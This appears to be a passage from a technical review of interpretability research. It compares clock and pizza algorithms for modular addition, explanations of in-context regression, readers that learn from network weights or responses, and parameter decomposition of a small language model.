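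No two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle when the modulus is odd, but for modulus 59 the factor can still be as small as 0.03. Different frequencies have different weak pairs, so circles can compensate for one another's weak pairs. When the researchers kept only one circle in the embeddings of the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while the network with ordinary attention still reached 100%.

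### Labels, probabilities and scores

Both networks answer every question correctly, so no test that looks only at their chosen answers can distinguish them on this task. The two algorithms do predict different scores, however, so they can be distinguished if scores count as output. After the researchers isolated a single circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

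A formula for the wrong algorithm can still fit fairly well, at 75% here, because the two formulas share the factor cos(w(a+b−c)). We therefore need to compare a good fit with that of a specific rival formula before treating it as evidence for an algorithm.

Probabilities contain the same information as differences between scores, but in a well-trained network the information can be hard to see. The average loss of 0.00000024 in Nanda and colleagues' network corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999998 for the right answer, which rounds to 1 at six decimal places. An experimenter comparing the algorithms through outputs therefore needs the scores themselves or very precise log-probabilities.

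Zhong and colleagues measured the dependence on a − b with *distance irrelevance*. They grouped pairs by their difference, then divided the average spread of the correct answer's score within a group by its spread over all pairs. A low value suggests the pizza algorithm. Distance irrelevance was 0.17 for their example network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

Another measure, *gradient symmetricity*, requires access to the network's internals. It compares how a score responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The pizza algorithm adds the embeddings first, so the two responses are the same, whereas in the clock algorithm they generally differ. Gradient symmetricity was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

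The researchers then trained many transformers with attention between these extremes. As attention got stronger, the networks tended to switch fairly sharply from resembling the pizza algorithm to resembling the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed stronger attention to make this switch. The two algorithms don't account for every network, however. Only 34% of the single-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work.

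### The case for one algorithm

Later research suggests that an ordinary MLP's algorithm is closer to the pizza than to the clock. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons, trained on addition modulo 23. After training, each neuron uses one frequency, w. Its input is cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where φ is a phase that varies by neuron, and its effect on the score of answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ).

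The doubled phase makes the neurons add correctly as a group. The experiments mainly used ReLU, but the algebra is easier if a neuron squares its input, as in the paper's theory:

```
(cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ))² = 2 cos²(w(a−b)/2) · (1 + cos(w(a+b)+2φ))
```

Multiplying this by cos(wc + 2φ) gives a single neuron's contribution, which is noisy because it depends on φ. If the neurons' phases are spread evenly around the circle, the terms containing φ cancel in the average, leaving

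```
cos²(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b−c))
```

This is the pizza score with its extra factor squared. With ReLU neurons, the same averaging gives the factor's absolute value instead of its square. Yip and colleagues describe such an MLP as performing numerical integration, since a sum over many neurons approximates an integral over φ.

The factor also changes the scores of wrong answers. In the squared version with all 11 frequencies at equal strength, adding 3 and 5 gives the right answer, 8, a score of 5.25. The answers 6 and 10, which are twice 3 and twice 5, get 2.375, and every other answer gets −0.5. A clock with the same frequencies would give every wrong answer −0.5. An experimenter could therefore look for this mechanism by checking whether a network's highest-scoring wrong answers are 2a and 2b.

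In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that Zhong and colleagues' two kinds of transformer use the same algorithm, and that the clock does not arise naturally. They found that most inputs to the MLP neurons are the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. In the clock, attention would already have added the angles, so these inputs would depend only on a + b.

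They prove that if the two waves have the same phase in every neuron, the inputs for one frequency form the pizza's disc. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus (the surface of a ring), which must span four dimensions. The clock's circle cannot occur under the theorem's conditions. They then examined the transformer that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock. For the frequency they tested, two dimensions held more than 99% of the variance and the points formed a disc, as in the published pizza model.

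This is good evidence against a pure clock. The evidence that the two kinds of transformer are the same is weaker. Across hundreds of trained networks, the phases were distributed very similarly, but the researchers report a "very strong difference" in gradient symmetricity in their table. Some neurons in transformers with ordinary attention also received a wave in a + b, which means attention had already done part of the multiplication. In one caption, the researchers conclude that neither kind of transformer performs vector addition, which contradicts the main text.

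*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, makes a more abstract argument by comparing the learned method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under this theorem, remainders for several smaller moduli can determine a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. A neuron in a trained network responds to a set of neighbouring answers on its circle instead of a single remainder. Each frequency arranges the answers differently around the circle, so a few frequencies together identify the right answer.

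The theory predicts that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough, and the number that trained networks used grew at about that rate. When the modulus was 66, which has several divisors, the networks also favoured frequencies that divide it, as computing exact remainders would require.

This description covers both the clock and pizza algorithms only because it omits the step in which they differ. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge this by comparing the two to different implementations of the same search procedure. The networks therefore share "one common algorithm" at McCracken and colleagues' level of description, but may not at the more detailed level that Zhong and colleagues use.

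Part of the disagreement with Nanda and colleagues comes from measuring different things. Nanda and colleagues needed products of waves to describe neurons' outputs after the ReLU, while McCracken and colleagues found that simple sums were enough to describe the inputs to first-layer neurons. Applying a ReLU to a sum of waves creates product terms, so both descriptions can be correct.

The one-algorithm view has not replaced the older one. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) and *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) still describe the clock and the pizza as distinct solutions, though they base this on earlier work and not on a new comparison. Researchers agree more about the waves themselves, which also appear in the recurrent networks described in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025).

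Networks that use the same algorithm can still respond differently to damage or further training. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs to add modulo 31 using various learning rules. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier algorithm, and none produced the alternative that Zhong and colleagues reported. But networks trained with the standard rule used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. Giving each neuron an equally strong learning signal raised this to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

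The spread-out networks were less affected when the researchers deleted neurons at random. The concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely because they had unused neurons. A test that fine-tunes a network, like the inductive bias probe, could therefore give different results for two networks that add in the same way.

### Two readings of group multiplication

Modular addition is the simplest case of multiplication in a *group*, a set of elements that one can combine and undo. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects also form a group, where multiplying a by b means doing b and then a. A network can also learn this group's multiplication table, but researchers have disagreed about how.

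Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the Fourier explanation to groups in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They proposed that a network uses a *representation* of the group, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying matrices corresponds to multiplying elements. The score for answer c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)^-1, which is largest when c is the product of a and b. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations in a plane. The trace is then 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), the same wave that Nanda and colleagues found.

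In 2024, Stander, Yu, Fan and Biderman studied networks trained under identical conditions and reached a different conclusion. As McCracken and colleagues summarize it, the networks used *cosets*, which are sets of elements that share some property. For example, all the rearrangements that move object 1 to position 3 form a coset.

A network can recognize this coset without multiplying matrices. If b moves object 1 to position x, and a moves whatever is in position y to position 3, then doing b and then a moves object 1 to position 3 exactly when x = y. A neuron can subtract a number that depends on y from one that depends on x and check whether the result is zero. The network can identify the whole rearrangement by combining many such checks.

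If a set of weights depends only on where a rearrangement sends object 1, then apart from a constant it belongs entirely to one of the group's standard representations. Both readings therefore predict weights concentrated in a few representations, so finding this pattern does not show that the network multiplies matrices. The readings differ over what the neurons do with those weights.

McCracken and colleagues favour the coset interpretation. It cannot apply directly to addition modulo a prime such as 59, because the only exact cosets are single numbers and the whole set. They therefore use sets of neighbouring answers, which they call approximate cosets.

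In 2024, Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross proposed a stricter test of such explanations, which is whether an explanation of the weights can be used to prove how accurate the network is. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements establishes its accuracy directly. A proof can take less work if the explanation covers many pairs at once. For example, the proof might show that the right answer should score higher than the others by a certain margin, and that the parts of the weights the explanation leaves out are too small to overturn this.

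A later, more complete explanation drew on both earlier ones. For rearrangements of five objects, it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained, and computing the guarantee took about a third as long as checking every pair. The researchers could not obtain a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

It is hard to derive such a guarantee from a vague explanation, because anything the explanation leaves out makes the bound worse. But failing to derive a guarantee doesn't refute an explanation, because the estimate of the leftover error may be too pessimistic. The proof also concerns the network's chosen answers, so two explanations that predict different scores could both lead to a proof that the same answers are right.

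### Regression from examples in the prompt

Zhong and colleagues mention another task in which transformers seemed to have rediscovered a known algorithm. In *in-context linear regression*, each prompt contains several example pairs, (x_1, y_1) to (x_n, y_n), and a new input x, for which the network has to predict y. Each y is the inner product of its x with a vector β, sometimes with added noise. Each prompt uses a new β, which the network is never shown, so β acts as a hidden state that stays fixed for the whole sequence.

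Akyürek and colleagues reported in 2022 that trained transformers made nearly the same predictions as standard statistical methods, including *least squares*, which picks the β with the smallest total squared error on the examples, and *ridge regression*, which also penalizes large values of β and suits noisy data. Which method matched best depended on the amount of noise and the depth of the network.

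These names describe a solution more than a way of computing it. One can find the least-squares β by inverting a matrix, by adjusting β in many small steps that reduce the error (*gradient descent*), or by other iterative methods. A network whose predictions match least squares might use any of these methods.

Von Oswald and colleagues looked at the weights. They showed that a single attention layer without the softmax can carry out one step of gradient descent. The QK circuit takes the inner product of the new x with each x_i, and the OV circuit copies y_i multiplied by a step size η. The layer's output is then

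```
Σ_i η y_i (x_i · x)  =  ( η Σ_i y_i x_i ) · x
```

The vector in brackets is exactly what one step of gradient descent gives if it starts from β = 0.

They then trained such layers from scratch and compared them with this construction. The predictions matched closely, and so did the weights after the researchers allowed for scaling one matrix up and another down. Networks with weights interpolated between the trained and constructed ones also worked well. This is a demanding check, because averaging two networks that compute the same function in different coordinates would usually give a poor network. For example, if two networks were identical except that one had both its value and output matrices multiplied by −1, the averages of those matrices would be zero.

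The result is convincing for this architecture, but a single linear attention layer can implement few other algorithms. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma proved in 2023 that, for standard random inputs, such a layer can do no better than one step of gradient descent. Deeper networks can implement more algorithms, and von Oswald and colleagues found that theirs did better than plain gradient descent. Those networks matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps.

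Fu and colleagues compared deeper transformers with *second-order* methods, which use the spread of the inputs to choose better steps. One is Newton's iteration, which improves an estimate m of the inverse of a number s by replacing it with 2m − m²s. (The same formula works for matrices, with the order of the products adjusted.) For a one-dimensional example, take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3). The sum of the squared inputs is s = 5, the sum of the products is 8, and the least-squares β is 8/5 = 1.6. Starting both methods at the same estimate, with a step size of 0.1, gives:

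| Stage | Gradient descent | Newton's iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| 3 | 1.400 | 1.500 |
| 4 | 1.500 | 1.594 |

Newton's third estimate equals gradient descent's fourth, and Newton's fourth equals gradient descent's eighth. From this starting point, every Newton estimate equals one from gradient descent, although from the third on, gradient descent takes more steps to reach it. A single set of predictions therefore can't distinguish the two methods, which differ in how quickly they approach 1.6.

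For this reason, Fu and colleagues took a prediction after each layer of the transformer, not just the last. Across the middle layers, the predictions improved at a rate that matched Newton's iteration, with each layer equivalent to about three iterations. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match each further layer. The transformers also did well on data that varied much more in some directions than in others, where gradient descent is slow.

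These results count against plain gradient descent with a fixed number of steps per layer. They are weaker evidence for Newton's iteration in particular, because other methods also converge quickly. The variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues used for deeper networks also accounts for the spread of the inputs, so the two groups' explanations are more similar than the labels "gradient descent" and "second-order" suggest.

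The dispute is therefore mostly settled for a single linear attention layer but still open for deep transformers with softmax attention and MLPs. For those, the evidence from outputs and layers shows how fast the predictions improve, but no one has matched the trained weights to a proposed algorithm as closely as for a single layer. D'Angelo and Flammarion's 2026 work on mirror descent included such a match in a three-layer network, but on a different task and with an architecture that makes the matrices unusually easy to read.

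## Comparing responses and weights across many trained networks

Most of the experiments so far concerned one network or a small group. Another design treats each network as a data point. An experimenter trains hundreds or thousands of networks on known sources, labels each with its source, and then trains a second model, here called a *reader*, to recover the labels of networks it has not seen. The reader can receive either the networks' weights or their responses to chosen inputs, so experimenters can compare the two kinds of evidence on the same question. Researchers call the field *weight-space learning*.

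### A thousand recurrent networks

Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024), in *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*, call methods that use a network's weights *mechanistic* and methods that only run the network *functionalist*. They trained 1,000 LSTMs (a type of recurrent network), each on one of 216 artificial languages. Every string in these languages is a run of a's followed by runs of b's, c's and d's. Each language has three offsets between −3 and 2, which are added to the number of a's to give the numbers of b's, c's and d's. With offsets of 1, −1 and 2, for example, the language contains abbddd and aabbbcdddd.

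A second set of 1,000 LSTMs learned to classify handwritten digits, which they received one tile at a time. Each network received digits rotated by an angle specific to that network.

Herrmann and colleagues compared six readers, each of which summarized a network in 16 numbers. An *emulator*, another LSTM, then used these numbers to imitate the network's predictions. The table gives the emulator's loss (lower is better) on networks whose languages or angles were new to the reader.

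| Reader | What it uses | Languages | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | Mean, spread and quantiles of each weight matrix | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Flattened weights | All weights in one long list | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| Parameter transformer | The weights of each neuron in turn | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| DWSNet | All weights, ignoring the order of the neurons | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Fixed inputs | Responses to a learned set of inputs | 0.023 | 0.017 |
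| Adaptive inputs | Responses to inputs that depend on earlier responses | 0.015 | 0.017 |

The two functionalist readers did best, but this test favours them because the emulator has to imitate behaviour, which these readers observe directly. Herrmann and colleagues therefore also used the summaries to predict facts about each network. The functionalist readers were again better at identifying the rotation, and the adaptive one was best at identifying the language. DWSNet gave the most consistent results for the digit networks' accuracy, training step and generalization gap (how much worse they did on new data).

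Adaptive inputs help because the reader can feed the network's predictions back to it. Given "ab", a network that has learned the language with offsets 1, −1 and 2 predicts another b. Repeating this process produces abbddd, which reveals all three offsets. A reader with fixed inputs has to guess the right number of b's before it can learn anything about the later letters. In an idealized version of the problem with six possible values for each offset, the proof by Herrmann and colleagues implies at most 18 questions for an adaptive reader and 180 for a fixed one.

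The trained reader learned a similar strategy. When it examined a network for the language with offsets −3, −1 and 1, it fed in strings from that language. But its training was unstable, and the confidence intervals for its loss and the fixed reader's overlap slightly.

### Neurons in any order

The order of a layer's hidden neurons is arbitrary, so each 32-neuron layer in these LSTMs has about 2.6 × 10^35 equivalent orderings. A model that takes the weights as a list has to learn that all of these orderings describe the same network.

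Herrmann and colleagues randomly shuffled the neurons while training the flattened-weights reader and the parameter transformer. Both readers still produced different summaries for copies of a network that differed only in neuron order. Layer statistics avoid this problem, but they discard so much information that two networks with the same statistics can behave differently.

DWSNet solves the problem through its architecture. Each layer computes a new value for every weight from the weight itself and from sums over the rows, columns and neighbouring matrices that involve the same neurons. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so reordering the neurons only reorders the new values, and a final pooling step makes the output independent of that order. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes another family of models that take weights as input and treat the network those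 weights come from as a graph.

Neuron order was probably not the main obstacle for the weight readers. DWSNet handles it exactly, but its losses were almost the same as those of the flattened-weights reader.

### The strong baseline of simple responses

*Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) compares readers on two kinds of image network. Each network of the first kind stores a single image by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its brightness, and the reader has to name the digit or item of clothing in the image. Networks of the second kind classify small photographs, and the reader has to rank the networks by test accuracy.

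For their baseline, Kahana and colleagues optimized 128 inputs, fed them to every network, and trained a small classifier or regressor on the outputs. They improved on this with *ProbeGen*, which produces all the inputs from one shared generator. The generator is a stack of linear layers, which limits how freely the inputs can vary and so reduces overfitting. The first two columns below give accuracy, and the last two give Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

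| Reader | Digits | Clothing | Photo classifiers | Photo classifiers, varied designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.398 | 0.418 | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Graph reader, weights only | 0.923 | 0.727 | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| Graph reader, weights and 128 responses | 0.976 | 0.745 | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| Simple baseline, 128 responses | 0.955 | 0.808 | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| ProbeGen, 128 responses | 0.984 | 0.877 | 0.957 | 0.932 |

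The simple baseline matched or beat the graph reader that used only weights, but its learned inputs were no better than unlearned ones. For the clothing images, accuracy was 0.856 with 128 random points and 0.808 with the learned points.

ProbeGen also needed much less computation. For a batch of 64 networks that store digits, it used 0.02 billion arithmetic operations, while the graph reader used 63.4 billion. For the photo classifiers, ProbeGen used 3.41 billion and the graph reader used 94.56 billion.

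These results are weaker evidence about the value of weights than the scores suggest. When a network stores an image, its outputs are that image. A reader given the network's responses at 128 points therefore has a sparse version of the image to classify, whereas a reader given the weights first has to work out what image they would produce.

Accuracy can also be predicted without learning much about how a network classifies. Kahana and colleagues noticed that more accurate networks gave more confident answers, even on ProbeGen's artificial inputs. A predictor that used only the entropy of each response scored 0.877 on the photo classifiers with varied designs, nearly as high as the simple baseline.

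### Stronger readers

In the most recent comparison, weight readers sometimes beat readers that use only outputs. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) introduced *HiddenProbe*, which also feeds learned inputs to the network but records the activations of every layer. The table compares it with ProbeGen and with the best weight reader the paper lists for each task. Scores are accuracies for the first two tasks and Kendall's τ for the others.

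| Task | Best weight reader | ProbeGen | HiddenProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored clothing images | 0.808 | 0.877 | 0.886 |
| Stored photographs, with extra copies for training | 0.634 | 0.563 | 0.606 |
| Accuracy of house-number classifiers | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.957 |
| Accuracy of transformers, digits | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.920 |
| Accuracy of transformers, news | 0.914 | 0.885 | 0.916 |

Some of these differences are small, and many of the weight readers' scores come from earlier papers, so the conditions may differ.

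HiddenProbe also blurs the distinction between responses and weights. Sarangi and colleagues prove that if a network with q parameters uses a smooth activation function such as tanh, its outputs on almost any 2q + 1 inputs determine its whole function. No finite number of inputs is enough for ReLU networks in general, because a network could always have a narrow bump between the tested inputs.

Recording the hidden activations greatly reduces the number of inputs needed. Consider a tanh network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and one output. It has 1,185 parameters, so the theorem calls for 2,371 inputs if the experimenter sees only the outputs. With the hidden activations, 33 inputs are enough, one more than the width of the widest layer. The experimenter then knows each layer's inputs and outputs and, for typical networks, can recover its weights by solving linear equations.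 A reader given enough activations therefore has the same information as one given the weights.

For large networks, researchers have mostly read a single weight matrix. How well this works depends heavily on the networks' starting weights. In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) trained two groups of 500 image classifiers, each on 25 classes chosen at random from the same 50. In one group, all the networks started from the same weights, produced by a single pass of training on other classes. In the other, each network started from its own random weights. They then used a linear reader to predict which classes each network had learned. Its accuracy was 0.844 for the first group and 0.502 for the second, where chance is 0.5.

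Later readers apply this finding to larger networks fine-tuned from the same starting network. The benchmark task is to identify which 50 of 100 image classes a network was trained on, so guessing again gives about 50% accuracy. In *What Linear Probes Miss*, Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026) multiply the weight matrix by learned vectors and read the products. Two different matrices can give identical products, so the method also uses products with the matrix's transpose and with matrices of the similarities between its rows and between its columns. This raised accuracy from 81.6% to 92.2% for the ResNet architecture and from 72.5% to 78.3% for DINO.

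In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) subtracted the ancestor's weights before applying the same kind of reader. Accuracy rose from 91.1% to 96.8% for ResNet but stayed at 77.9% for DINO. When the reader learned what to subtract, accuracy reached 97.3% for ResNet and 79.1% for DINO. Much of the information these readers use therefore comes from how fine-tuning changed the weights.

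There is no good comparison with whole-network responses on this benchmark. The networks classify different sets of objects, so the same output can mean "apple" in one and "bicycle" in another, and Kahana and colleagues say their method can't handle this. Heo and colleagues report a score for ProbeGen, but apparently for a version they applied to a single layer.

### Regimes in changing data

The source of each network's data was known in these experiments, but in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, Guan (2026) tried to recover unknown regimes from two datasets that changed over the years. One, Fakeddit, contains Reddit posts labelled as true or as one of five kinds of misleading content. Guan divided it into 35 periods of 60 days. The other contains Yelp reviews labelled by star rating, divided into 56 periods of 90 days.

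For each period, Guan trained ten small classifiers from different random starting weights. He matched up their hidden neurons, compressed each network's weights to three numbers, averaged these over the ten networks, and fitted an HMM to the resulting sequence. Each observation in this HMM summarizes ten trained networks, and each hidden state is a stretch of time. He did not allow the process to return to an earlier state. The fitted HMM divided the Fakeddit data into 11 states and the Yelp data into 15.

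If the states are real regimes, a classifier should do better on other periods from its own state than on periods from different states. Guan measured this with the F1 score, averaged over classes and adjusted for how hard each test period was.

| Advantage of staying within a state or block | Fakeddit | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| HMM states | 0.109 | 0.018 |
| HMM states, comparing periods equally far apart | 0.027 | 0.006 |
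| Blocks of equal length | 0.104 | 0.017 |

The states help predict where accuracy will fall, but most of their raw advantage disappears once the comparison accounts for the time between periods. Cutting the timeline into equal blocks works almost as well as the HMM.

Guan did not check whether the boundaries matched real-world events, leaving this to future work. The boundaries did tend to fall where the mix of labels changed. On Fakeddit, how well classifiers transferred between two states had a rank correlation of −0.88 with the difference between the states' label mixes and −0.62 with the distance between their weights. Measuring the label mix also does not require training 350 networks.

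Guan therefore tested whether the states predict anything beyond the label mix and the passage of time. In a regression on Fakeddit, the states had a remaining advantage of 0.038. The evidence for hidden regimes in the Yelp weights is weak. The corresponding figure there was −0.0003, which Guan counts as a small positive effect because shuffling the states usually gave lower values, and another version of the test gave an advantage of 0.005.

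### Identifying a process and carrying it out

Each of Guan's classifiers was trained on a single period and classifies one post or review at a time, so the transitions between regimes exist only in the sequence of networks. Even a perfect segmentation would therefore not mean that any one classifier contained the process that moves from one regime to the next.

The same limit applies when the source is a known HMM. Suppose we trained networks on Mess3 at two settings, α = 0.6 with x = 0.15 and α = 0.85 with x = 0.05. After a single 0, the correct probability of another 0 is 0.392 at the first setting and 0.674 at the second. A reader could use this one response to tell the two groups apart. But a network that used only the latest token, and so did not track beliefs over longer sequences, would give the same response. A weight reader could distinguish the groups just as easily by finding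 whichever weights stored that probability.

In the adaptive reader's summaries of the networks that Herrmann and colleagues trained, networks trained on the same language form a cluster, and each cluster includes networks that range from generating the language well to generating it badly. The reader can thus detect a language's influence even on networks that have not mastered it. This trace of the training data may be a by-product of learning the process or only of a partial attempt to learn it.

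All of these readers learned to predict facts about a network's data, training or performance. To train a reader to identify how networks compute, an experimenter would need many networks labeled by algorithm, such as clock and pizza networks for modular addition. Even then, a functionalist reader could not distinguish networks with identical outputs, as Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge. A weight reader could in principle succeed, but only if someone had already worked out the algorithms of enough networks to train it.

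## Decomposing the weights of a language model

Nobody knows the process that generated a language model's training text, so researchers have no predicted operator or decay rate to look for in its weights. They first have to divide the weights into parts that might do separate jobs, then ask what each part does. Neurons and attention heads are the obvious candidates, but a head can perform several computations or share one with other heads.

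*Parameter decomposition* instead learns how to divide the weights. It aims to write them as a sum of simple parts, only a few of which are needed for any one input. In 2025, researchers applied early versions mainly to toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun, et al., 2026) extended the method to a complete, though small, language model. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, led the project.

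### One matrix, several splits

The matrix

```
W =   2   1
      1   2
```

turns an input (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). We can write it as a sum of two *rank-one* matrices, each of which reads a single direction of the input and writes a single direction of the output. There are many ways to do this, including:

```
Split A:     2    0         0    1
             1    0    +    0    2

Split B:    1.5  1.5       0.5 −0.5
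            1.5  1.5   +  −0.5  0.5
```

Both sums equal W, so the matrix alone gives no reason to prefer either split. But suppose every input is a multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1). For the input (1, 0), the first part of split A gives the correct output, (2, 1), and the second part gives zero, so we could remove the second part. Split B needs both parts, which contribute (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5). If the inputs are instead multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), split B needs one part for each input and split A needs two. If we choose the split that needs fewer parts per input, we therefore choose A for the first dataset and B for the second. If the inputs point in all directions, almost every input needs both parts of either split, so this rule doesn't favor either one.

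Counting parts can also be misleading. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Split A needs two parts for (1, 1). We could reduce that to one by adding the first matrix of split B as a third part and using it only for that input, because it gives the correct output of (3, 3) by itself. The three parts no longer add up to W, so we also need a correction that subtracts the third part. This is the start of a lookup table, with a separate part for each input. We can expose it by leaving some of the supposedly unneeded parts in place. If we remove only the correction, the output for (1, 1) is (6, 6) instead of (3, 3).

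### The four requirements

Bushnaq and colleagues want a decomposition with four properties:

- **Parameter-faithful:** the parts add up to the original weights.
- **Minimal:** each input needs as few parts as possible.
- **Mechanistically faithful:** the needed parts give the original output whichever of the other parts are also present.
- **Simple:** each part does as little as possible.

The third property excludes the lookup table above. To find parts that come close to meeting all four requirements, the researchers use the following procedure:

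1. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one *subcomponents* U_c V_c^T plus a remainder. V_c is the direction a subcomponent reads and U_c the direction it writes. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, and a penalty keeps the remainder small.
2. They run the original model on some text and feed its activations to a second network. For every subcomponent at every token position, this network estimates a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent should not affect the output.
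3. They multiply each subcomponent by g + (1 − g)r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays, while one with an importance of 0 can be removed, kept or weakened. The remainder always has an importance of 0.
4. They choose the values of r in two ways, at random and by an automated search for the combination that changes the model's output most.
5. They adjust the subcomponents and the second network to make both changes in output smaller, with a penalty on high importances.

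An additional penalty applies to subcomponents that are needed often. Without it, a single rank-one matrix could combine two unrelated jobs that never occur together.

The second network's published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model in the experiment. It also receives the tokens that come after each position, which the language model does not. The decomposition simplifies the weights, but the rule for when each part matters is inside a larger network that nobody has explained.

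### How well the parts reproduce the model

The language model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large text dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not its embeddings. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 ended up in use. On average, 205 were needed at each token position.

The table compares the loss of the original model with that of several reduced versions. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach each reduced version's loss.

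| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, no remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

Keeping about 2% of the active subcomponents at each position thus preserves much of the model's ability, but the difference is not trivial, since the model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about an eighth of its training.

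The worst-case results are poorer. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search for damaging combinations, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So removing only "unneeded" parts can make the model's predictions worse than uniform guessing.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is an unreasonable requirement. A model's inactive parts each add a little noise, which normally cancels out, but a search could remove only the parts whose noise is negative. To limit this, they applied the same values of r to all 128 test sequences, so the search couldn't exploit accidents of a single input. The failure at 160 steps is therefore hard to attribute to noise alone. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but they expect that much more is achievable.

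They also compared the decomposition with transcoders trained to imitate the model's MLP layers. With the usual training methods, the decomposition increased the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active parts. The decomposition had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained only to reproduce activations layer by layer.

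When the researchers also trained transcoders on the final output, the best one increased the loss by only 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the decomposition. But these transcoders had learned to work only when each received the original model's activations. When they instead received activations containing errors from the replaced layers below, the loss increased by about 3. The decomposition performed about equally well in both conditions. This suggests that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for a particular test setup, which a subset of the model's own weights is less able to do.

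Transcoders also tend to split a general feature into narrower ones when they have room for more. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight. Between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use every time, by a different count from the one above, whereas the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the space available. At least by this measure, the decomposition does not become a lookup table when given more room.

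### Attention shared between heads

Each layer of the model has six attention heads, and a query or key subcomponent can extend over all of them. Within a head, the attention score between a receiving position d and a source position s is a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

```
score = Σ_c,c'  (x_d · V_c) (U_c · U_c') (x_s · V_c')
```

Here c is a query subcomponent, c' is a key subcomponent, and x_d and x_s are the vectors at the two positions. The middle factor uses only the parts of U_c and U_c' that belong to that head. It also changes with the distance between the positions, because the model rotates its queries and keys by an amount that depends on position.

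The second layer has 15 active query subcomponents and 48 active key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs. One pair is needed almost everywhere, with its query part active at 96.7% of positions and its key part at 99.8%. Its contribution is largest at short distances in several heads, so it directs attention to recent tokens. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no noticeable effect on it.

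The same query part also pairs with a key part that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, and how far back it reaches differs between heads.

Every query and key subcomponent in this layer spans more than one head. This alone is weak evidence that heads share computations, because the method rewards sharing by counting a subcomponent that spans six heads as one, where separate subcomponents for each head would count as six. The removal experiment is better evidence, since it shows that several heads depend on the same direction in the residual stream.

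### Closing a bracket

To see how parts in different layers work together, Bushnaq and colleagues gave the model the text `< u , v`. The model predicts the closing bracket `>` with a probability of 0.547. They then re-estimated importances for this prediction alone, again with random and worst-case removals, and kept 158 subcomponents.

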